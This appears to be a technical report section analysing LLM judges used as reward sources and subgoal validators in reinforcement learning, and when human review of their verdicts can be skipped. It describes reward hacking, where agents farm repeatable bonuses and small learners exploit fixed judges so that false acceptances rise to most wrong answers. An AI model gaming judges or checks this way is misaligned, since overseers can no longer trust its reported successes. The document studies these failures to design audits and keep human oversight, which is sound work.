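False acceptances tend to do more damage than false rejections because they reward the agent for the wrong behaviour, while a false rejection usually just withholds a bonus and leaves the agent to learn without it. However, the experiments that compare the two errors are weaker than they first appear. Even a correct subgoal can do harm if the agent can collect its bonus repeatedly.

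### How each error spreads

After every move, a Q-learning agent adjusts its estimate for the action a that it took in state s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, including any bonus, and max Q(s′, a′) is the agent's highest estimate for any action in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

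Suppose the loop wrongly stores square 3 of the frozen lake, a dead end, with a bonus of 0.5. Suppose also that α is 0.5, γ is 0.95, every estimate starts at zero, and the agent never slips. When the agent first steps from square 2 to square 3, its estimate for that move rises to 0.25. The next time it steps from square 1 to square 2, its estimate for that move rises to 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.12. Within a few episodes, a trail of positive estimates leads from the start to the dead end, and an agent that has never reached the present has no other trail to follow.

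If the validator instead rejects a good subgoal, no trail forms, and the agent learns as slowly as it would have without the subgoal. In elsciRL, however, the search then proposes another state, which the validator may wrongly accept.

False rejections do more harm when the judge is the agent's main source of reward. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) studied agents that learned to follow written instructions from demonstrations. In this kind of training, a classifier learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's and rewards the agent for resembling the expert. The classifier can therefore learn to reject successful attempts because the agent made them. The study found that these errors significantly hindered learning.

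### How a correct subgoal can trap an agent

Osborne and colleagues don't say whether an agent can earn their bonus more than once per episode, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that the agent earns 0.5 every time it reaches a subgoal, and that it can step off and back on again. It then collects the bonus every second move. With a discount factor of 0.95, these bonuses are worth

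0.5 + 0.5γ² + 0.5γ⁴ + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ²) = 0.5 / 0.0975 ≈ 5.1

Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the agent collects no more bonuses. The best policy is now to stay near the subgoal forever. A limit of 100 moves per episode hardly changes this, because fifty bonuses are still worth about 5.1. An agent on the subgoal would prefer a goal one move away only if the bonus were below about 0.1.

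This could explain why the Q-learning agent failed in both elsciRL mazes. In the double-T maze, the only stored position is right beside the goal, so an agent could step back and forth without finishing. In the U-maze, the first stored position is beside the start. Removing the bonus at test time doesn't help, because the agent's policy is already fixed.

Paying the bonus only once per episode prevents the endless loop but can still reward a detour. If the goal is six moves away, going straight there is worth 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. A detour that reaches a subgoal on the second move and the goal on the tenth is worth 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.95⁹, or about 1.11, so the agent takes it. The detour still leads to the goal, but on slippery ice the agent could slide into a hole during the four extra moves.

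*Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* compares the two ways of giving the subgoal bonus. In Crafter, agents that received the bonus every time they completed a subgoal scored 15.5%, those that received it once per plan scored 17.6%, and those that received no bonus scored 16.1%. The system checks subgoals with rules, so errors by a language-model judge did not affect these scores.

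The gap between giving the bonus once and giving it every time is 2.1 points, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.4. This favours giving it once, but doesn't establish that giving it every time is worse than giving no bonus. The study's claim that a one-time bonus gives agents an incentive "without compromising optimality" is too strong. As the detour shows, a single bonus can change the best policy, and an agent in this system can earn the same bonus again under its next plan.

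### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of extra rewards to the form of the reward and described a safer form. It uses a potential Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it seems. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a subgoal has a potential of 0.5 and the square beside it has a potential of 0. Stepping onto the subgoal adds 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, to the agent's reward. Stepping off subtracts 0.5, which is 0.475 after one move's discount. The two cancel, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the round trip. The same is true if a judge has given the potential to the wrong square.

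The same cancellation happens over a whole episode of T moves:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_(T−1) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, and the last potential is zero if every state that ends the episode has a potential of zero. In that case, the extra reward changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy without it is still the best with it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, any other change to the reward except rescaling it may make a worse policy look best.

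If the potential is attached to a single square, the agent loses the credit as soon as it moves on. A designer can instead base the potential on how many subgoals the agent has completed, provided the agent's state records this number. The agent then keeps most of the credit on its way to the next subgoal.

The guarantee doesn't cover learning speed. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given this kind of extra reward makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial value estimates include the potential. A judge's mistake therefore acts like a bad initial estimate. Experience can correct it, but a bad enough estimate may keep the agent from reaching the goal before training ends.

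### Using a language model's scores as the potential

Hounwanou and colleagues have a language model rate from 0 to 1 how close a state s is to completing a subgoal g, then multiply the rating by a constant c to get the potential Φ(s, g). They argue that wrong ratings, in any state, don't change which policies are best.

They checked this on an example with three states and two actions, using four sets of potentials they had written themselves. The best policy stayed the same each time, even with potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the reward. But they haven't trained any agent with this form of reward. Their training trial, in which the agent never got past its first step, set c to zero because scoring the states would have taken about two model calls per move, or weeks of computing on their hardware.

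Their argument also has two gaps, one of which concerns the end of an episode. When the potential was 1 everywhere, the value of the best policy in their example fell from 0.90 to 0.71. If only the starting potential had mattered, it would have fallen to −0.10. The difference of 0.81 is the final term, γ²Φ(s₂), which remained when the episode ended after two moves. This term did no harm in an example with only one ending, but on the frozen lake, a high rating for a hole would reward the agent for falling in.

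The other gap appears when the agent moves on to a new subgoal. Both terms of the formula use the old subgoal, so the potentials no longer cancel at the switch. Suppose c is 1 and the model rates the current state 1 for the finished subgoal and 0.1 for the next one. Before discounting, the agent keeps the difference of 0.9, which works like an ordinary completion bonus. A false acceptance could then change the best policy. Using the new subgoal g′ in the first term would close this gap, making the formula γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g).

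### Similarity scores as rewards

The best-known evidence that false acceptances are worse comes from a 2024 paper by Huang, Liu and colleagues. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* trained agents in three games with long tasks and rare rewards. A vision-language model compared the agent's behaviour with an instruction, and the agent received more reward when the cosine similarity between the two was higher. Some models saw only the latest frame, while others saw a series of recent frames.

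| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| For exploring unfamiliar situations | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| For similarity, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| For similarity, recent frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents rewarded for similarity did no better than agents with no extra reward, and much worse in two of the games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the task was to fetch a key and leave the room, they earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

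Huang and colleagues point out that agents can do badly even when the reward model has a precision of 98% on test data. The test data came from expert play, while a learning agent gets into many situations that an expert avoids. However, the 98% figure is for Crafter, where they also found that their fixed instructions held the agent back, for example by not covering zombie attacks. Some of the poor results in that game would probably have occurred even with perfect verdicts.

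An experiment compared the two kinds of error directly by replacing the model with correct rewards from the game's own data and then adding mistakes. One version removed a given percentage of the subgoal rewards. Another kept them all but added a single reward of 0.1 at each of many other places, covering the same percentage of the map. The added rewards did more damage than the removed ones.

This comparison is uneven because, on a map with 1,000 positions and 10 subgoals, a 10% error rate would remove one correct reward but add about 100 false ones. An agent in training does have far more opportunities to earn a false reward than to miss a real one, so the test is realistic in that respect. But it doesn't show that one false acceptance does more harm than one false rejection.

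The researchers then tried a stricter reward. It pays only once, when the similarity passes a high threshold, and pays less for instructions that the model often marks as complete:

reward = max(1 − p, 0) above the threshold, and 0 below it

Here p is how often the instruction passed the threshold in the previous round of training. In MiniGrid, using the threshold and giving the reward only once raised the latest-frame agent's score from 12.4 to 31.2, and subtracting p raised it to 37.5, still well below the 55.5 for exploration alone. Combining the stricter reward with the exploration reward scored 57.7 in MiniGrid, barely better than exploration alone, and 0.267 in Montezuma's Revenge, a clear improvement. In Crafter, the full stricter reward lowered the score from 9.4 to about 8.0.

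A threshold can also make a yes-or-no judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026), on training robots, reports that a model asked for a direct verdict was too optimistic. Counting an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false acceptances on 40 hand-labelled attempts.

### Training a phone agent on a judge's verdicts

Wang and colleagues tested whether better judges produce better agents. They trained UI-TARS-7B, a small model that operates a phone, with four sources of reward: the benchmark's rule-based checker and three language models using the researchers' simple method of judging. Each attempt earned 1 if the checker or judge accepted it and 0 otherwise.

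The training algorithm, GRPO, compares eight attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above their average. If two of the eight succeed and the judge is right about all of them, the average score is 0.25. Each success is then 0.75 above average, and each failure is 0.25 below.

If the judge also accepts one failure, the average is 0.375. That failure is 0.625 above average, so the algorithm reinforces it as strongly as the real successes. If the judge rejects one of the two successes, the average is 0.125 and the rejected success is 0.125 below it. The algorithm then makes a correct way of doing the task less likely, rather than just failing to reinforce it. In this example, the false rejection pushes the agent in the wrong direction less strongly than the false acceptance does.

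The accuracy and precision figures below come from comparing the verdicts with human labels. The success rates come from the rule-based checker.

| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all tasks | Final success rate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | – | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | – | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
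| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

The more accurate the judge, the more often the agent succeeded. The checker leads partly because the same program supplied the reward and graded the agent. An agent can learn to satisfy the checker even where people would disagree with the verdict. Wang and colleagues therefore treat 54.6% as an upper bound.

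GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 had higher precision, and the agent trained on its verdicts scored 2.7 points higher on the easy tasks. This fits the idea that false acceptances are the more harmful error. The researchers call the result suggestive because it depends on choosing each agent's best saved version. At the end of training, the two agents tied at 25.9% on the full set of tasks.

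Luck in training could also easily account for the 2.7-point difference on the easy set. That set has 61 kinds of task, and each agent attempted each kind three times, so the difference is five attempts out of 183. The reported computing time suggests that each source of reward had only one training run.

### Judges can become less accurate during training

A judge's error rate may rise once an agent learns from its verdicts, because the algorithm reinforces whatever the judge accepts. If the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, the agent produces that kind more often, and the judge then has to assess more of the cases it gets wrong.

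Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this with two small language models that learned to solve school mathematics problems. The judges, also language models, saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and they didn't change during training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. These are the results for the larger learner (1.5 billion parameters) with three judges from the same family.

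| Size of judge | False-acceptance rate, before training | False-acceptance rate, steps 101–150 | Learner's accuracy, before training | Learner's accuracy, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56% | 98% | 61% | 43% |
| 3 billion | 36% | 78% | 61% | 59% |
| 7 billion | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |

False-acceptance rates rose in all 12 pairings of learner and judge, from 16–56% to 47–99%. Accuracy on new problems stayed about the same or fell. Larger judges held up better than smaller ones from the same family, but even the best ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers. One wrong solution that was accepted had every step right except the last sum.

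The larger learner's accuracy rose by about 5 points when it was rewarded for correct answers instead of a judge's approval, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judges. The smaller learner made no detectable progress with either kind of reward, so its results are weaker evidence about the judges. The models are small and the task is narrow, so these rates may not apply to stronger judges or other kinds of agent.

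One remedy is to keep updating the judge. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), the WebRL system trains its reward model on the agent's own recent attempts, so the model learns from the behaviour it currently has to judge. But the survey describes keeping judges reliable during long training as an open challenge.

elsciRL avoids this particular problem, because the agent can't influence verdicts that the validator gives before training starts.

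## When can the check replace human review?

A language model's check can replace human review when wrong acceptances are so rare or so cheap that looking for them costs more than it saves. Let p be the chance that an accepted verdict is wrong, which is 1 minus the judge's precision. Let C be the average cost of acting on a wrong acceptance, and R the cost of having a person look at one. It makes sense to skip the review if

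p × C < R

The break-even error rate is R / C, so a judge with 95% precision can be good enough for one job and far too weak for another.

### A cheap case and a costly one

Suppose a program tries hundreds of plans in a simulator overnight and keeps the ones whose agents do best on the original task. A wrong subgoal spoils one training run, which costs 5 cents of computing time. Human review costs 25 cents per match if the reviewer earns $30 an hour and takes 30 seconds for each. (The prices in this section are invented.) Review would cost more than it saves even if every match the model accepted were wrong.

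The harm an error does depends on how the result is used, though. At the same speed, checking the eight matches that Osborne and colleagues published would take one person four minutes and cost $2. A wrong match in a published experiment can waste hours of other researchers' time, so this review is clearly worthwhile.

Suppose a laboratory robot has to put a flask in a rack, and it lets go when the judge accepts "the flask is in the rack". A wrong acceptance breaks the flask and ruins the sample, which costs $500. A person can check the camera image in one minute, which costs 50 cents. Skipping the human check therefore saves money only if fewer than 0.1% of acceptances are wrong. With a judge of 99% precision, the average loss would be $5 per acceptance, ten times the cost of the human check. In the robot test by Li and colleagues, the best model was right 82.5% of the time.

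The rule needs a believable figure for C. An average that leaves out a rare but very expensive accident makes skipping review look safer than it is, and some harms, such as an injury, can't sensibly be given a price.

### How many verdicts to check

To estimate p, a person labels a random sample of accepted verdicts from the same environment, model and prompt. Even if the sample contains no errors, the true error rate may be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

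upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Claiming with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of acceptances are wrong requires a sample of about 300 acceptances with no errors. Each error in the sample raises the sample size needed. The table gives exact sizes at this confidence level.

| Errors in the sample | To show a rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
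| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The auditor should choose the sample size in advance. Adding cases after a disappointing result and stopping once the figures look better makes the bound too optimistic.

For the laboratory robot, a person would have to review about 3,000 cases without finding an error to show that the check's error rate is below 0.1%, which would take about 50 hours. If the robot handles only 1,000 flasks a year, reviewing every one would take less time, about 17 hours a year.

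The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which is often false. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, found that attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of cases by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

m is the number of attempts per task, and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. One of the collections had 520 attempts from 13 tasks. Its design effect was 17.6, so those attempts carried about as much information as 30 independent ones.

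The same problem would affect an audit of elsciRL. Suppose 300 accepted matches come from 30 user requests, ten from each, and the errors within a request have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the sample is equivalent to about 55 independent matches. If the audit finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 5%, not the 1% that 300 independent matches would give. Checking one match from each of 300 requests avoids the problem.

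### Five steps at 95%

A plan is only as good as all of its steps together. If each accepted step has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a five-step plan is entirely right with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

With ten steps the figure is 60%. For a five-step plan to be right 95% of the time, each step needs a precision of about 99%.

If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, about 77% of five-step plans are entirely right. Errors may not be independent, but the share must still fall between 75%, if no plan contains more than one wrong step, and 95%, if all five steps are wrong whenever one is. Because 77% is close to the lower end, it is a reasonable figure for planning.

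If errors are independent, five steps at 95% precision produce a faulty plan 23% of the time. An auditor can avoid assuming independence by sampling whole plans and counting how many contain an error. Reviewers may also be able to save time by checking the finished task once instead of checking each of the five steps. This only works if it is acceptable to discover any damage after the task is finished.

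### When the estimate expires

An error rate applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. A new model version, prompt or language adapter can change how often the judge accepts right and wrong states. A different planner, harder requests or a higher limit on rounds of revision can lower precision even if the judge behaves as before. If the agent trains on the judge's verdicts, the error rate can also rise during training, as it did in Haosen Wang's experiment.

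Some estimates of a judge's reliability still hold when conditions change. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) set a judge's confidence threshold using answers from one group of chat models and tested it on answers from another. The judge still met its target for agreement with people in more than 90% of trials. But the task stayed the same, so this is a milder change than a new environment.

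A small regular audit can detect a large rise in the error rate. If a person checks 30 random acceptances a month and the error rate rises from 1% to 10%, the next sample has a 96% chance of containing at least one error. If the rate rises to 5%, the chance is 79%. But a single error is weak evidence of such a rise, because a sample of 30 has a 26% chance of containing at least one error even if the rate is still 1%.

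### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Review doesn't have to be all or nothing. In the method of Jung and colleagues, the judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is at least λ, and it abstains otherwise. A person can then take the remaining cases. The method chooses λ so that

P( judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ ) ≥ 1 − α

The user sets α, the tolerated rate of disagreement, and δ, the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails. The program then finds the threshold λ using a calibration set, a sample of cases that people have labelled. It starts with a very strict threshold and calculates an upper bound on the judge's rate of disagreement with people, like the bound in the audit above. It then relaxes the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds α.

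This saves much work only if the judge's confidence is informative. When GPT-4 judged chat answers, the probability it gave to its own verdict overstated how often people agreed with it. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the model several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the results. This reduced the typical gap between confidence and agreement from about 22 percentage points to 10.

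They tested the method on pairs of summaries and pairs of chat answers, where the judge had to pick the one people preferred in each pair. Cheaper models judged first and passed uncertain cases to stronger ones. Most tests used 500 labelled examples for calibration and set δ at 10%, so the method should meet its target in at least 90% of trials.

| Task | Target agreement | Cases the judges decided | Trials that met the target |
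|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Chat answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |

On the chat answers, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to judge every case. Raising agreement to 85% meant leaving more than a third of the cases undecided. The safety margin was also necessary, because without it, a threshold chosen to meet the target on the calibration set met it on new summaries in fewer than half of the trials.

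The guarantee assumes that calibration cases and new cases are independent draws from the same population. It holds only on average, so the judge could be much worse on one kind of step if it does better on others. It also covers only agreement with the majority of people, who can be wrong. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which presents a later method of this type, similarly warns that its guarantees do not certify correctness.

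Other recent methods also let the judge abstain. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among the comparisons where the judge gives a verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies a second kind of automatic evaluation to uncertain cases before abstaining, which leaves fewer cases undecided.

### Rejections are easier to automate than acceptances

elsciRL relies on the acceptances, so it needs a guarantee about those specifically, rather than about all verdicts together. Gan and colleagues set separate error limits for the attempts a judge accepts and those it rejects. They account for repeated attempts at the same task by resampling whole tasks, and they use a threshold only if the error rate stays within the limit in nearly all resampled sets. This method is approximate and lacks the earlier method's exact guarantee, but it held up in their simulations and on new tasks.

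With an error limit of 10%, a small trained judge could reject 30% of customer-service attempts and 59% of web attempts without human review. At six minutes per review, this would save about 30 hours per thousand customer-service attempts and 59 hours per thousand web attempts. On new tasks, only 1% to 3% of the rejected attempts had actually succeeded.

At the same limit, no judge could automatically accept any attempts in any of the seven collections tested. Even at a limit of 20%, automatic acceptance was possible only for customer service, where it covered 27% of attempts. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, didn't solve the problem. It could reject 70% of the web attempts but none of the customer-service ones. Rescaling its confidence wouldn't help, because the method uses only the judge's ranking of the attempts.

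These results come from one training run per judge, and a judge that reads short state descriptions may do better. But the results support keeping the user's confirmation in elsciRL, because removing it would mean automating the harder part of the task.

### Using a cheap detector to choose what to inspect

The simple text classifiers that Advani trained can't determine whether a task is complete, but they can rank cases for a human reviewer. They take about a millisecond per conversation on an ordinary processor, while a language-model judge takes about four seconds.

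About 7% of Advani's customer-service conversations were false successes, after excluding conversations in which the agent admitted failure or its message was ambiguous. Suppose a company's refund agent has the same rate, each false success that goes unnoticed costs the company $50, and a six-minute review costs $3. Reviewing every conversation breaks even at a rate of 6%, so at 7% it is only slightly better than reviewing none. Reviewing only the conversations that the classifier ranks as most suspicious is much better. These are the costs per 1,000 conversations if reviewers recognise every false success they see.

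| Share reviewed | False successes found, out of 70 | Cost of review | Cost of missed cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| 5% | 36 | $150 | $1,700 | $1,850 |
| 10% | 50 | $300 | $1,000 | $1,300 |
| 20% | 62 | $600 | $400 | $1,000 |
| All | 70 | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |

The real savings would probably be smaller. The detection rates behind the table imply an AUROC of about 0.91, but the classifiers scored only 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks they hadn't seen in training. The rates therefore seem to come from an easier test, on tasks that also appeared in training.

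A classifier also needs new labels when it is used in another business. Advani found that 50 to 100 examples of each class raised the AUROC in a new domain from about 0.69 to between 0.79 and 0.83. If 7% of conversations are false successes, finding 50 of them by random sampling requires reviewing about 700 conversations, which takes about 70 hours. Language also changes over time, and a classifier trained on conversations from 2024 models scored about 0.7 on those from newer models.

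Reviewers should therefore also read a few random conversations that the classifier didn't flag. Otherwise nobody will know how many false successes it misses.

### Correcting a success rate

A researcher can compare two agents without knowing which verdicts are wrong, because the comparison only requires knowing how often each agent succeeds. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate that rate by correcting the share of attempts that a judge accepts.

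As before, let π be the true share of successes, t the rate at which the judge accepts successes, and f the rate at which it accepts failures. The judge then accepts a share a of all attempts, where

a = πt + (1 − π)f

and solving for π gives

π = (a − f) / (t − f)

In one of their examples, the judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures. If it accepts 60% of an agent's attempts, the true success rate is 50%. If it accepts 30%, the true rate is zero, because it would accept that many even if every attempt failed. The acceptance rate matches the true success rate only when the true rate is 75%.

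The rates t and f are estimated from human-labelled cases, so they are uncertain too. With 1,000 judged attempts and 200 labelled cases, half of them successes, the method of Lee and colleagues gives a range of about 40% to 60% for the 50% success rate. Labelling 200 of the agent's own attempts and ignoring the judge would give a narrower range, about 43% to 57%.

A judge that recognises successes and failures equally well must be right more than about 85% of the time to improve on direct labelling, even in the most favourable case. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on chat comparisons, and none met the researchers' condition for an improvement, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

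The correction still works when the success rate changes, as long as t and f stay the same, whereas several other methods become biased. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when there are few labelled cases. If those cases differ from the ones the judge meets in use, the result can also be biased in a way the usual diagnostics don't detect.

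A corrected average can't tell a user whether the match on the screen is right, so it is no substitute for confirming individual subgoals.

### Human reviewers make mistakes too

So far, the calculations have assumed that a person who looks will find the error. If reviewers catch only a share h of wrong acceptances, review prevents less damage, and the rule becomes

skip review if p × h × C < R

In the refund example, if reviewers caught half of the false successes, a full review would cost $4,750 per 1,000 conversations, compared with $3,500 for no review. Skipping review would then make sense only because the review was poor, since the judge would be no more trustworthy than before.

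Independent reviewers often disagree. In the phone test by Wang and colleagues, pairs of people gave the same label 88.4% of the time. If everyone was equally accurate and their errors were independent, each person was wrong about 6% of the time. Labels with that many errors can't establish that a judge's error rate is below 1%, so an audit needs several reviewers per case or better evidence. The cases a judge leaves to people are also harder to label. On the chat comparisons, people agreed with the majority 90% of the time when the judges of Jung and colleagues had given a verdict, but only 82% when the judges had abstained.

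Seeing the model's verdict can make human review worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label texts and showed some of them a language model's suggestions. Those who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they reported more confidence and often adopted the model's labels. When the researchers used these labels to grade language models, the models appeared to perform better. An audit could overestimate the judge's precision in the same way if reviewers can see its verdicts. However, the labels in this experiment were matters of interpretation, and seeing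 a model's answer may influence reviewers less when the question has a clear answer.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Showing people its top two answers helped them when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong, and in those cases they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The same problem could undermine selective judging, which sends people the cases where the judge is least reliable. The study found no such pattern when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

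Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. A person who confirms a match for their own request in elsciRL is closer to the experts, although Osborne and colleagues accepted square 3 on the frozen lake despite their expertise.

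A better display may not be enough to make human review more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of a computer-using agent. With a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy barely changed.

Reviewers also need to see the right evidence. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that the layer a reviewer can observe limits how reliable a human check can be.

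The simplest improvement is to ask for the person's decision first. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier research found that people rely less on an AI's recommendation when they commit to an answer before seeing it. elsciRL could show the user's original request and the state, and hide the validator's verdict until the user has decided. It could also mix in some rejected matches, so that the user can't assume every match shown has passed. This would also reveal false rejections.

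The program could then show the verdict and let the user reconsider. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a measure of automation bias that would fit this design. The measure is how often people abandon a correct first judgment after receiving wrong advice.

### Matching the review to the conditions

Four conditions determine how much review a judge needs. The judge must be able to read the facts that decide whether a step is complete. Someone must be able to undo an error without excessive effort or expense. A recent audit must have measured how often the judge accepts wrong states and what share of its acceptances are wrong. The agent must not be training on the judge's verdicts.

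In the published elsciRL experiments, errors were reversible and the agent couldn't influence the validator, but nobody had measured the validator's error rates. The loop therefore belongs in the second row of the table, even with a good adapter, and the user's confirmation should stay. In every row, a program should replace the judge if it can check the condition directly.

| Facts readable | Error reversible | Error rates measured | Agent not trained on verdicts | Review |
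|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Skip routine review if p × C < R, and audit a small random sample regularly |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Review acceptances until the sample is large enough, unless a look costs more than an error |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Audit new acceptances throughout training, and stop if the error rate rises |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Measure the error rates before training starts, then audit throughout |
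| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Review every acceptance before acting on it, unless the upper bound on p is below R / C |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Review every acceptance before acting on it |
| Yes | No | No | Either | Review every acceptance before acting on it |
| No | Yes | Either | Either | Give the judge better evidence and measure again; until then, a person checks the environment |
| No | No | Either | Either | A person inspects the environment itself before anything happens |
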